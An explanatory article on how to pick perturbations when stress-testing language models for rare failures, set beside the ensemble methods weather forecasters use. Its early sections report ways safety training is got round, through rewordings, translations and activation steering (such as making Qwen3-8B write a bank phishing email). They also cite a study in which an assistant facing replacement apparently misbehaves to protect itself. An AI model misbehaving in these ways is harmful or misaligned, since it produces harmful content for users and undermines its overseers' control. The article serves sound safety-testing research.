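# Choosing perturbation directions when stress-testing AI models for rare failures

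## What can be perturbed in a stress test, and what is the test looking for?

In a stress test of an AI model, a tester changes something about the model or its situation and watches for misbehavior. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, might give out a recipe for a dangerous chemical, leak a document or suppress a warning. Safety training makes such failures rare, but they still matter. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a developer may evaluate a model on thousands of examples, while in public use it may process billions of queries a day.

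The deliberate change is called a perturbation. There are far more possible perturbations than anyone can try, so the tester needs a rule for choosing among them. The tester can perturb at random, use feedback from the model to search directly for the failure, or find the changes that the system amplifies most and try those. Weather forecasters have used the third approach since the 1990s. Which rule makes sense depends a good deal on what the tester can change and what the test is for.

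### Answers as draws from a distribution

For testing purposes, a language model is a function from text to a probability distribution over answers, and each reply is one draw from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software picks the most likely next word at every step, and at temperature 1 it samples words in proportion to the model's probabilities.

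Write x for a prompt and o for an answer, and let B(o) equal 1 if the answer shows the target behavior (the misbehavior the test is looking for) and 0 if it does not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as

p(x) = probability that B(o) = 1, when o is a random answer to x.

A prompt with p(x) = 0.001 looks perfectly safe to a tester who asks once.

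A judge, usually a second language model with written instructions, computes B. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the instructions given to the same judge model. A measured failure rate therefore always depends on the judge, and a test can find only the failures its judge detects.

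### Four places to push

**Wording.** A tester can reword a request without changing its meaning, for example from "How do I get a refund?" to "What's the way to get my money back?" In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025, each in its standard English wording and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. To check how much of this was due to chance, they also ran the standard wording five times on two of the models, at temperature 0 like the rest of the experiment, and none of the 370 requests newly turned unsafe. The instability was greater in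 *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which covers requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses. About 25% of its prompt sets got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers across five paraphrases.

**Surrounding context.** A model also works from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier conversation, retrieved documents and descriptions of its tools. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer-service agent that relies on an outdated policy document and approves a refund the current rules prohibit. They perturb an agent's inputs by removing something it needs, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. All ten models they tried did worse at their tasks, though task success is not the same as good behavior. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measures the safety of the actions an agent takes through its tools. Claude's rate of safe behavior was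 74% with a system prompt that encouraged tool use and 95% with one that stressed safety. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 16% and 73%.

**Environment.** A change of environment alters, roughly, the facts of the situation in which the model acts. In one scenario from *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, an AI assistant picks out the workplace messages a chief executive ought to see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The tester can remove that threat, add a human reviewer or change the date. The study varies twelve such factors across eleven scenarios. The border with context, which is roughly the material the model works from, is blurry because a language model learns about its environment only through text.

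A tester can also perturb a model's **activations**, the long vectors of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. With access to the model's weights, the tester can add a vector at some layer while the network processes the prompt. For example, the open model Qwen3-8B refuses to write a phishing email that imitates a bank. The post *Power Steering* describes adding a suitable vector partway through the network, after which the model writes the email in response to the same prompt. An ordinary user cannot do this, so a failure found this way leaves open whether the perturbation is reachable, meaning whether any real input could push the activations to the same place. The advantage of perturbing activations is that the tester can measure the distance and direction between two activation vectors and can use calculus. Nobody has an equally natural way to say that one rewording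 of a prompt is twice as large as another.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

Two very different models could each fail in one conversation out of 10,000. In model A, one prompt in 10,000 always produces the failure and the others never do. In model B, every prompt produces it with probability 0.0001.

Over 10,000 conversations, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% for either model. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk; for given prompts x₁ to xₙ it is 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)). Their worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the prompts. For model B it is always 0.0001, while for model A it is 0 unless the prompts include the bad one, which raises it to 1. Repeating an ordinary prompt therefore won't expose model A's failure, and the tester has to try different prompts. Rewording doesn't help with model B, so the tester must either sample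 the same prompt many times or find a way to make the bad answer more likely.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolate model A's problem by varying only the input. They draw inputs from a fixed distribution, have the model always choose its most likely output, and estimate how often a given output appears. Angell and colleagues instead keep the requests fixed and vary the random sampling. They gave several models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording crafted to get past the safety training). When Phi-4 always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.0% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1% of them.

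Real models mix the two kinds of rarity, and a perturbation can turn one into the other. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without instructing it to attack. Qwen2.5-7B's probability of giving a harmful answer was 0.0002 for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and 0.45 for the rewording "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" The probability can therefore differ greatly between two ordinary phrasings of one question, but this was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a typical one.

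### One failure, many kinds, or a rate

The question of what a stress test should look for came up earlier in simulated tests of cars and aircraft. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines separate formal problems for finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely such disturbance and computing the probability of failure. For language models, it helps to distinguish between finding one failure, finding many kinds of failure and estimating how often failures occur.

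One failure proves that a safeguard does not hold, but someone who wants to repair the model needs to find the others too. Methods that are good at finding one failure are often bad at finding the rest. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such methods usually settle on one failure, such as the most likely or most severe. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, no wording was the most dangerous for every model. On average, a single wording exposed only about 53% of the requests that all five exposed together, and it took about three to reach 85%. A tester who stopped after finding the worst wording would have missed many of these requests.

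Estimating a failure rate requires a distribution that describes how often each kind of prompt or situation comes up. A search discards that information because it goes wherever the failures are. Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem because their first scenarios typically produced no misbehavior, and they had to modify them until some appeared. They warn that such tuning can mislead. If a tester adjusts a scenario in which the AI faces replacement until the AI misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior, the drop doesn't establish that the AI was protecting itself. The tester tuned the scenario with the threat in place, and almost any change to a tuned scenario will tend to lower the rate. They reduced the problem by tuning on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and they report how much each factor changes the odds of misbehavior instead of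 presenting the raw rates as facts about the models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish estimating the probability of rare outputs from exploring what those outputs are like.

### Growth and harm

To perturb the system where it amplifies changes most, we need a measure of amplification. Let δ be a small change to the activations at an early layer. The resulting change at a later layer is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian matrix. Each entry of J is the rate at which one number in the later layer changes as one number in the earlier layer changes. The growth of δ is the size of the later change divided by the size of the earlier one, |Jδ| / |δ|.

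The singular value decomposition, a standard operation, sorts directions by growth. The first is the unit-length direction with the largest effect, as *An exploration of the J lens* explains for the map from a layer to the model's output. This direction is the leading singular vector, and its growth is the leading singular value. Each later direction has the largest growth among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use the top few as steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that a tester adds to the activations to change behavior. The directions depend on the prompt because J does.

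The three rules for choosing a perturbation now look like this:

- Random perturbation draws δ from a distribution, for instance uniformly from all vectors of a given length. It maximizes nothing.
- Adversarial search maximizes a score for the target behavior, such as the judge's score or the elicitation probability.
- Growth-maximizing perturbation fixes the length of δ and maximizes the size of the later change, whatever that change may be. The judge plays no part until afterwards.

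The leading singular vector solves the growth problem for small δ. The linear approximation no longer holds for larger δ, so *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* trains a vector step by step to change a later layer's activations as much as possible.

A toy system with 5,120 input directions, the width of Qwen3-14B's activations, illustrates the difference. The system multiplies a push along direction 1 by 10, along direction 2 by 1 and along direction 3 by 0.1. Pushes along the other directions have no effect. Each of the first three directions produces a separate output, and the output from direction 2 is the harmful one.

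| Push of length 1 | Size of the output change | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Along direction 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Along direction 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Along direction 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| In a random direction (root mean square) | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The figure in the random row follows from the number of dimensions. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so the 5,120 squared components average 1/5,120, the square root of which is 0.014. Only about one random push in 6,000 would raise harm by 0.05 or more. Adversarial search finds direction 2 and raises harm by the full 1, provided its score registers small changes in harm. Growth maximization finds direction 1, where the output changes ten times as much but harm does not increase. If the tester also asks for the second-best direction, growth maximization returns direction 2, and the judge has to examine only two candidates.

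More generally, a unit push along a singular vector changes harm by the vector's growth times the overlap between the output it produces and the harmful output, which ranges from −1 to 1. In the table, the overlap for direction 1 is zero. If it were only 0.2, a unit push along direction 1 would raise harm by 2, more than a unit push along direction 2 could. The tester can compute growth without knowing what harm looks like, but needs to know that to compute the overlap.

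Real models can also amplify a few directions much more than the rest. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) finds that the singular values of Gemma-2-2B's layers peak sharply at the top, so a few directions dominate, though a real network does not ignore all the others. Large changes in a real model's output can also be harmless. *Power Steering* reports that some vectors that greatly shifted the model's output probabilities changed little more than the formatting of the answer.

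## How do weather forecasters find the errors that grow fastest?

A computer weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid. Forecasters call this estimate the analysis. It is always slightly wrong because observations are imprecise and leave large gaps. The errors grow as the model steps forward in time. *Ensemble Forecasting* (Leutbecher and Palmer, 2007) compared pairs of forecasts for the same moment that had started 12 hours apart. At first, the differences doubled about every two days. After about 20 days, the two forecasts were almost as different as two states of the atmosphere picked at random.

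How quickly errors grow depends on the weather. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different initial conditions, and look at how far they spread apart. On 26 August 2005, three days before Hurricane Katrina came ashore near New Orleans, the storm's possible tracks varied widely in the midnight ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The tracks in the noon ensemble were much closer together, and Katrina followed a path near the most likely of them.

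### Fifty runs for a billion dimensions

ECMWF's main ensemble has 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed one, and its model's state has about a billion dimensions, according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026). Fifty perturbations can cover only a tiny part of that space. An exact equation describes how a probability distribution of initial states evolves, but Leutbecher and Palmer note that solving it numerically is impractical even with 100 dimensions.

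ECMWF explains why using 50 random perturbations, the simplest choice, is risky. If the runs stay close together, the forecaster can't tell whether the weather is unusually predictable or the perturbations have missed the few directions in which errors grow. Someone testing an AI model has the same problem when random perturbations all lead to good behavior.

A more basic problem with unstructured noise is that the forecast model can damp it. Palmer (2018) recalls in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* that Tony Hollingsworth, a head of research at ECMWF, added independent random noise at each point of the initial state and expected it to grow. Instead, the noise decayed exponentially because the model smooths out small-scale detail. ECMWF needed perturbations that would survive in the model and then grow.

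### Growth in a system where everything decays

Eigenvectors are a natural place to look for growing errors. Let M be the Jacobian of the forecast from the initial state to some fixed time later. An eigenvector of M is a direction in which M only scales a perturbation, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1, any perturbation eventually dies out when M is applied repeatedly.

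In the 1980s, Palmer, one of the designers of ECMWF's ensemble, compared perturbation growth and leading eigenvalues for two large-scale flow patterns over the Pacific and North America. Perturbations grew much more strongly on one pattern, but the other had the larger leading eigenvalue. Palmer spent some weeks looking for a bug before remembering a seminar in which the meteorologist Brian Farrell had argued that eigenvalues are a poor guide to growth over a few days.

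The matrix M with rows (0.9, 3) and (0, 0.5) reproduces the puzzle. One step turns a perturbation (a, b) into (0.9a + 3b, 0.5b). The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so every perturbation eventually decays. But the leading singular vector, about (0.28, 0.96), becomes 3.17 times as long in a single step. The table compares its length over more steps with that of a perturbation along (1, 0), the eigenvector that decays more slowly.

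| Steps | Size, starting along (0.28, 0.96) | Size, starting along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4.27 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4.55 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

The eigenvalues are right about the distant future, but the first perturbation takes 20 steps to fall below its original size.

The vector grows because its two components shrink at different rates and so cancel less. The second eigenvector is about (−0.99, 0.13), almost exactly opposite to the first, (1, 0). The short vector (0.28, 0.96) is the sum of 7.48 units of the first and 7.26 units of the second, which nearly cancel. One step later, 6.73 units of the first remain but only 3.63 of the second, so they cancel much less and their sum is longer. Palmer illustrates the mechanism with a similar pair of decaying eigenvectors and adds that it occurs wherever the wind has shear, meaning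 that its speed or direction changes from place to place. Shear is present nearly everywhere in the atmosphere.

### Computing singular vectors without writing down the matrix

Singular vectors measure growth over a chosen period directly. The squared size of the later change is

|Mδ|² = δᵀMᵀMδ,

where Mᵀ, the transpose, is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The matrix MᵀM is symmetric, so its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another even when those of M are almost parallel. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the growth factors. If δ has length 1 and components a₁, a₂ and so on along these eigenvectors, the squared size of the later change is σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂² + …, where σ₁ is the largest growth factor. The sum is greatest when all of δ lies along the first eigenvector, which is therefore the leading singular vector. In the example, MᵀM has the rows (0.81, 2.7) and (2.7, 9.25). Its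 larger eigenvalue is 10.04, the square of 3.17.

For a real forecast model nobody can write M down, since a billion variables would give it 10¹⁸ entries. Forecasters use two computer programs instead. Both depend on the particular forecast around which they linearize, which is why the singular vectors change with the weather:

- The **tangent-linear model** takes a small perturbation δ of the initial state and computes Mδ. Programmers derive it by differentiating the forecast code line by line.
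- The **adjoint model** works backwards. It takes a pattern w at the final time and computes Mᵀw. If w picks out, say, the temperature in Paris on day two, a single adjoint run gives the sensitivity of that temperature to every variable in the initial state. Without an adjoint, the forecaster would need a separate forward run for each variable.

Running the first program and then the second multiplies a perturbation by MᵀM. Each round trip multiplies the part of the perturbation along each singular vector by the square of that vector's growth, so after enough round trips the part along the leading singular vector dominates. In the example, suppose we start from (1, 0), which only shrinks under M. The forward step gives (0.9, 0), and the adjoint step turns that into (0.81, 2.7). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.29, 0.96), which is already close to the leading singular vector.

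ECMWF uses the more efficient Lanczos algorithm, which keeps the vectors from earlier round trips and extracts many singular vectors from them together. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2023) gives a limit of 70 iterations for 50 singular vectors. The calculation uses a coarse grid with points about 300 kilometers apart. ECMWF runs it separately for each hemisphere, because errors grow faster in winter and most of the leading vectors would otherwise lie in the winter hemisphere. A tester who ranks all perturbations by growth could have the same problem if most of the top-ranked ones affect a single, very sensitive part of the system.

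Each forecast in the ensemble gets a random combination of the singular vectors, with coefficients drawn from a bell curve that Leutbecher and Palmer cut off at three standard deviations so that no run starts from an unrealistic state. ECMWF therefore samples at random within a small space of fast-growing directions. The calculation supplies only the directions, so the forecasters set the size of the perturbations by trial, adjusting one number until the ensemble spreads about as much as it should.

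The main obstacle is obtaining the adjoint. According to Palmer, ECMWF had one because its method for estimating the initial state also needed it, but other centers had none. *Generating Initial Conditions for Ensemble Forecasts*, by Hamill, Whitaker and Snyder, describes an alternative. Forecasters run an ensemble of 100 forecasts, find the weighted combination of members that has spread the most by the end, and apply the same weights to the initial states. This needs no derivatives, but it can only find directions that are combinations of the 100 members.

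### Fastest growing among plausible errors

So far "size" has meant ordinary length, which makes little sense for a state that mixes degrees, meters per second and units of pressure. The forecaster has to choose a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation, and has to do so twice. With D as the matrix that defines size at the start and E as the one that defines it at the end, the leading singular vector maximizes

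(Mδ)ᵀE(Mδ) / δᵀDδ.

The final norm defines which forecast errors matter, and the forecaster can restrict it to one region or one variable. The initial norm determines which perturbations count as small. Choosing the initial norm takes more care, because a perturbation can rank among the fastest-growing either by ending up large or by measuring as small at the start.

In theory, the best choice of D for the initial norm is the inverse of C, the covariance matrix of the analysis errors. C describes how large the error in each variable typically is and how the errors vary together. In directions that observations constrain well, the error variance is small, so even a small perturbation has a large norm. Leutbecher and Palmer point out that if the errors are Gaussian, all perturbations of equal size in this norm are equally likely. Maximizing growth then means finding which of these equally likely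 errors leads to the largest forecast error.

Suppose that the forecaster in the example knows the second component ten times as precisely as the first, with error standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. A unit push along (0.28, 0.96) would then require an error of almost ten standard deviations in the second component, which will practically never happen. With the recommended norm, the leading direction becomes (0.95, 0.03), and a one-standard-deviation error along it produces a forecast error of only 0.95. The system still amplifies errors in the second component as strongly as before, but those errors are usually small.

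Hamill and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simplified global model. They ranked perturbations by their contribution to the forecast error. The second-ranked perturbation grew less than the third, fourth and fifth, but it ranked above them because it started out large.

With this norm, as long as the linear approximation holds, the singular vectors also evolve into the principal axes of the distribution of forecast errors. The leading few therefore capture as much of the forecast's uncertainty as any set of that many directions can.

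Forecasters know C only roughly. ECMWF instead uses total energy, a weighted sum of the squared perturbations in wind, temperature and surface pressure, which it regards as a useful stand-in for the error statistics. Other norms would give very different leading vectors. Denhard's (2020) slides, *ICON EPS update*, describe two. A norm based on the rotation of the air penalizes small-scale perturbations, so the leading vectors are the size of continents or larger. A norm based on the streamfunction, a smoother description of the same flow, penalizes large scales and favors patterns smaller than a typical weather system.

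Palmer considers this dependence on the norm a strength of singular vectors, because forecasters can use the norm to include what they know about real errors in the calculation. Critics have treated it as a weakness. Palmer's argument is convincing to the extent that forecasters have such knowledge. If they choose the norm for convenience, which errors count as "fastest growing" depends partly on the units of measurement. The same issue arises with language models, where the plausible perturbations are those that real inputs could produce.

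### Why two days?

The forecaster must also choose the period over which to maximize growth, known as the optimization time. In the two-by-two example, one step gives the direction (0.28, 0.96) and growth of 3.17, while three steps give (0.16, 0.99) and growth of 4.59.

ECMWF uses a 48-hour period, which Leutbecher and Palmer describe as a compromise. The period has to be short enough for the linear model to remain a good approximation, which it does for only about one or two days when errors in large weather patterns are of realistic size. It also has to be long enough to find perturbations that will keep growing later in the forecast. When the linear model includes condensation, the leading vectors become smaller in scale and grow faster, and the approximation becomes inaccurate sooner. Studies that included condensation recommended 24 hours. Saito, Hara and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison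 of initial perturbation methods for the mesoscale ensemble prediction system*, also used 24 hours for one of the methods they tested in short-range forecasts around the 2008 Beijing Olympics. They included humidity in the energy norm and reduced its weight so that the leading vectors would contain larger humidity perturbations.

In the tropics, ECMWF's linear model produced perturbations that appeared to grow rapidly but grew far less in the full forecast model. ECMWF computes a few singular vectors around each active tropical cyclone instead of perturbing the whole tropics. Anyone who uses the method elsewhere should also run the perturbation through the real system to check that it grows there.

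### Breeding

The US National Meteorological Center (now part of the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, or NCEP) began running ensembles in 1992, the same year as ECMWF. Its method, by Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay, needs neither a linear model nor an adjoint:

1. Add a random perturbation to the analysis.
2. Run the ordinary forecast model from both the perturbed and the unperturbed state, for between 6 and 24 hours.
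3. Subtract one result from the other.
4. Shrink the difference back to the size of a typical analysis error.
5. Add it to the newest analysis and repeat from step 2.

After several cycles, little of the original random pattern remains, and the result is a bred vector. Forecasters repeat the process from other random perturbations to get bred vectors for the other members of the ensemble.

If the perturbations are small, each cycle multiplies the perturbation by M and rescales it. Palmer likens this to the power method, a standard procedure for finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix. In the two-by-two example, a perturbation that starts at (0, 1) grows by a factor of 3.04 in the first cycle, then 1.38, 1.08 and 0.98. The growth factor settles at 0.9 and the direction at (1, 0), so breeding ends with a perturbation that shrinks at every step. A perturbation about 74 degrees away from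 it would more than triple in one step.

The two directions are related, though. After one step, the leading singular vector has turned from (0.28, 0.96) to lie along (0.99, 0.15), only 9 degrees from the bred vector. Singular vectors are the directions in which the coming growth will begin, while bred vectors result from growth that has already happened. *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014), a review, describes the bred vectors used in forecasting as perturbations that have just grown the fastest, as opposed to those that will.

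The example makes breeding look worse than it is in practice because its matrix never changes and allows no lasting growth. The atmosphere does allow lasting growth. Leutbecher and Palmer cite a simplified global model with 1,449 variables in which about 100 independent directions grow on average over the long run. A bred vector in a real forecast will therefore usually grow, though other perturbations may well grow faster.

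There is also a good argument for looking at past growth. An analysis blends new observations with the previous short forecast, so some of the error that grew in that forecast remains in the analysis. If real errors are mostly of this kind, bred vectors resemble them more closely than singular vectors do. Palmer objects that observations correct large-scale errors well but barely affect errors smaller than the gaps between observations, whereas breeding shrinks the entire pattern by the same factor.

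Breeding also tends to find the same direction repeatedly, because perturbations that start in different directions drift towards the leading one. Both columns of the table above would do this if we rescaled them at every step. *On the Orthogonalization of Bred Vectors* (Keller, Hense and colleagues, 2010) describes a German system whose bred vectors were so alike that the ensemble spread far too little. The team at first had to inflate the vectors artificially, and then fixed the problem by recombining them into mutually perpendicular ones. NCEP had by then replaced simple breeding with a related transformation. Singular vectors avoid the problem because each one is perpendicular, in the initial norm, to those before it.

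### Perturbed observations

Canada's weather service, which introduced its ensemble in 1995, tries to reproduce the process that creates analysis errors rather than search for the errors that grow fastest. The forecasters add random noise to each of the latest observations. The noise is about as large as the error they expect from that kind of instrument. They then compute an analysis from the altered observations in the usual way, and repeat this with fresh noise to get a set of analyses. Each analysis starts a forecast, and those forecasts feed into the next round of analyses.

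This method also uses random perturbations, but Hollingsworth added noise directly to the model state, whereas here the analysis procedure turns noise in the observations into physically coherent patterns. The errors are large where observations are scarce, and they include those that grew during the previous cycle. Ideally, each analysis is a random draw from the states the atmosphere might really be in. Forecasters then don't need to search for fast-growing errors separately, because these appear in the ensemble about as often as they occur in reality.

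However, a fair sample requires accurate error statistics. Leutbecher and Palmer give the example of wind measurements from satellite images, whose errors are correlated over distances of up to about 800 kilometers, and note that most systems ignored such correlations. Errors in the forecast model are even harder to describe. If the assumed errors are too small or have the wrong pattern, the ensemble's perturbations will have the same flaw.

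ECMWF has combined the two approaches since 2010. Each forecast in its ensemble starts from one of 50 analyses computed from perturbed observations, with a random combination of singular vectors added. According to ECMWF, the perturbed analyses sample errors that have grown in the past, while the singular vectors sample errors likely to dominate the forecast from about day two. ECMWF's experiments indicate that the perturbed analyses do not yet represent the initial uncertainty reliably, though in principle they should be enough on their own.

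### Perturbations too large for a linear model

In a linear model, doubling a perturbation doubles its effect and reversing it reverses the effect. The best direction is therefore the same at every size. A real forecast model does not behave like this once perturbations are large or have a long time to grow. *The sensitivity and stability of the ocean's thermohaline circulation* traces the usual remedy to work by Mu and Duan in 2003. Their method, the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP), keeps the full model. If F(x) is the forecast from the initial state x, the CNOP is the perturbation δ that maximizes

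|F(x + δ) − F(x)|, subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

The CNOP depends on ε, the largest perturbation that the forecaster considers realistic. Suppose a system turns a perturbation of size a in one direction into an output of 2a, and a perturbation of size b in a second direction into an output of b + 3b³, with the two outputs at right angles. The leading singular vector is the first direction, because the cubed term is negligible for tiny perturbations. At a size of 0.1, the first direction still produces the larger output, 0.2 compared with 0.103. At a size of 1, the second direction produces the larger output, 4 compared with 2. The CNOP switches from the first direction to the second when ε passes about 0.58. A linear analysis would miss this switch because it ignores the cubed term.

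Forecasters have to search for this perturbation step by step, because no eigenvalue calculation can find it. The forecaster starts with a guess for δ, runs the full model and computes how a slight change in δ would affect the final difference. The forecaster then adjusts δ to increase that difference, scales δ back if its size exceeds ε, and repeats the process until the difference stops increasing. The search can stop at a perturbation that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so it is sensible to try several starting points. To get an ensemble, *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) finds the best perturbation, then the best one perpendicular to it, and so on, much as with singular vectors. It gets the derivatives from an AI weather model, which is a neural network that standard software can differentiate automatically, so nobody has to write an adjoint by hand.

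*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) compared CNOPs with random perturbations in FuXi, an AI weather model, and WRF, a conventional physics-based one. In both models, the CNOP changed the five-day forecast more than any of the random perturbations did. The agreement between two different kinds of model is the more informative part of the result, because a working optimizer should beat random perturbations in the model it optimizes.

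Forecasters can look for the error that most changes one part of a forecast, rather than the forecast overall. *Tracing Uncertainties of Extreme El Niño Prediction to Mesoscale Ocean Currents* (2026) looks for the error in ocean currents that most damages a forecast of sea surface temperature in one region of the tropical Pacific about a year later. It limits the error to 5% of the average size of the currents' departures from normal conditions. This method is close to adversarial search, since a tester would only have to replace the temperature error with a judge's score.

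## Did fast-growing perturbations make better weather forecasts than random ones?

In full-scale weather models, fast-growing perturbations produced better forecasts than random noise. They had little advantage over random perturbations that look like real weather, or over perturbations that imitate real analysis errors. These results depend on how forecasters score an ensemble.

### Scoring an ensemble

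Nobody can tell from one day's weather whether a 30% chance of a storm was the right forecast, so forecasters score ensembles over many days.

One check compares an ensemble's spread, which is the typical distance of its members from their average, with the typical error of that average. Ideally, the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble, so the two should match. If the error is larger, the ensemble is overconfident. The spread should also be larger than usual on days when the error is larger than usual.

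A second check is the **rank histogram**. Forecasters sort the members by temperature, for example, and record where the true temperature falls among them. With 20 members there are 21 possible positions, all equally likely in an ideal ensemble, so the truth should fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 cases out of 21. If it does so more often, the ensemble is missing possible outcomes.

**Reliability** means that events forecast with a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. If it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every day is perfectly reliable, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score takes both reliability and this ability to distinguish into account. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The forecaster who always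 says 20% scores 0.16, and one who is always certain and right scores 0.

### Bred vectors, singular vectors and perturbed observations

In *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC* (1993), Toth and Kalnay reported that ensembles of two forecasts with bred perturbations did better than much larger ensembles with random perturbations. Two forecasts can't give useful probabilities, so this is mainly evidence that their average was accurate.

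It was hard to tell which perturbations worked better by comparing national weather services, because the services also differed in their forecast models, analyses and ensemble sizes. Hamill, Snyder and Morss therefore tested three perturbation methods in one simplified model of the mid-latitude atmosphere in *A Comparison of Probabilistic Forecasts from Bred, Singular-Vector, and Perturbed Observation Ensembles* (2000). They used the same model to generate the "true" weather, so the forecasts contained no model error. Each method produced 25-member ensembles for 20 starting dates. The table gives Brier scores for forecasts of winds above 60 meters per second.

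| Ensemble | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed observations | 0.0215 | 0.0502 |
| Perturbed observations, recentered | 0.0280 | 0.0603 |
| Singular vectors | 0.0274 | 0.0636 |
| Bred vectors | 0.0290 | 0.0615 |

The perturbed-observation ensemble scored best, but partly for a reason unrelated to the choice of directions. The average of its 25 perturbed analyses was usually closer to the truth than the single unperturbed analysis at the center of the bred and singular-vector ensembles. When the researchers centered its perturbations on that same unperturbed analysis (second row of the table), its Brier scores were no longer significantly better than those of the other two ensembles.

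The recentered ensemble kept two other advantages. Its rank histograms were close to flat, and its spread was larger on days with larger errors. The bred and singular-vector perturbations were designed to be about the same size every day, so their initial spread did not vary with the day's uncertainty. By day five, their spread had become related to the error.

The singular vectors grew much faster than the perturbations from perturbed observations, but the slower ones still produced enough spread. In real forecasts the truth often falls outside the ensemble, and some forecasters had concluded that they needed faster-growing perturbations. Hamill and colleagues reply that errors in the forecast model may be the cause, in which case forecasters should represent those errors separately. Their perfect-model experiment supports this reply, but it can't measure how much of the missing spread in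 real forecasts comes from model error.

Bowler (2006), in *Comparison of error breeding, singular vectors, random perturbations and ensemble Kalman filter*, extended the comparison to random noise. The test model has 300 variables arranged in a ring and, like the atmosphere, is chaotic. Bowler ran 1,000 forecasts with 20 members for each of five methods. Two of the methods were ensemble Kalman filters, which use the ensemble to estimate how errors vary together and then update the members with new observations. One was the full filter, and the other was a version that needs much less computation. Bowler adjusted all five ensembles to have the correct spread at the equivalent of two days.

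The full filter and the random noise had the most accurate averages, followed by the filter that needs less computation, then singular vectors, then breeding. Breeding did badly because its perturbations were nearly identical. The singular vectors probably covered too little of the ring. Each was concentrated on a small part of it, and a local disturbance spreads to slightly fewer than 40 variables over a whole forecast, which is equivalent to about 12 days. Ten such vectors could leave parts of a 300-variable system almost unperturbed. They did much better when Bowler shortened the ring to 40 variables.

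Random noise did well because analysis errors at neighbouring points are almost independent in this model, unlike in real weather, so independent noise imitates them well. Bowler does not expect the same result in a full weather model and therefore added a harder test, in which the ensemble also had to supply the error statistics for the next analysis. The average analysis error was 0.0174 with the full filter, 0.0296 with bred vectors plus some noise, and 0.0369 with noise alone. Adding singular vectors to the noise made the result worse. With bred vectors and no added noise, the analysis drifted permanently away from the truth.

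Descamps and Talagrand (2007), in *On Some Aspects of the Definition of Initial Conditions for Ensemble Prediction*, compared the same methods, except random noise, in a small chaotic model and a simplified three-level model of the atmosphere. The full Kalman filter performed best, followed by the filter that needs less computation, breeding and singular vectors. They concluded that ensembles predict future uncertainty best when they best sample the uncertainty in the present state.

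These were all simplified models. *Comparison between Singular Vectors and Breeding Vectors as Initial Perturbations* (Magnusson, Leutbecher and Källén, 2008) used ECMWF's real forecast model for 46 cases between 1 December 2005 and 15 January 2006. It compared singular vectors with simple breeding and with a version of breeding that scales the perturbations to the estimated analysis error in each region. Singular vectors were somewhat better in the Northern Hemisphere and almost level with the regionally scaled bred vectors in the Southern Hemisphere. In the tropics, the regionally scaled bred vectors were the best of the three for the first six days, partly because ECMWF's singular-vector ensemble started with very small perturbations there.

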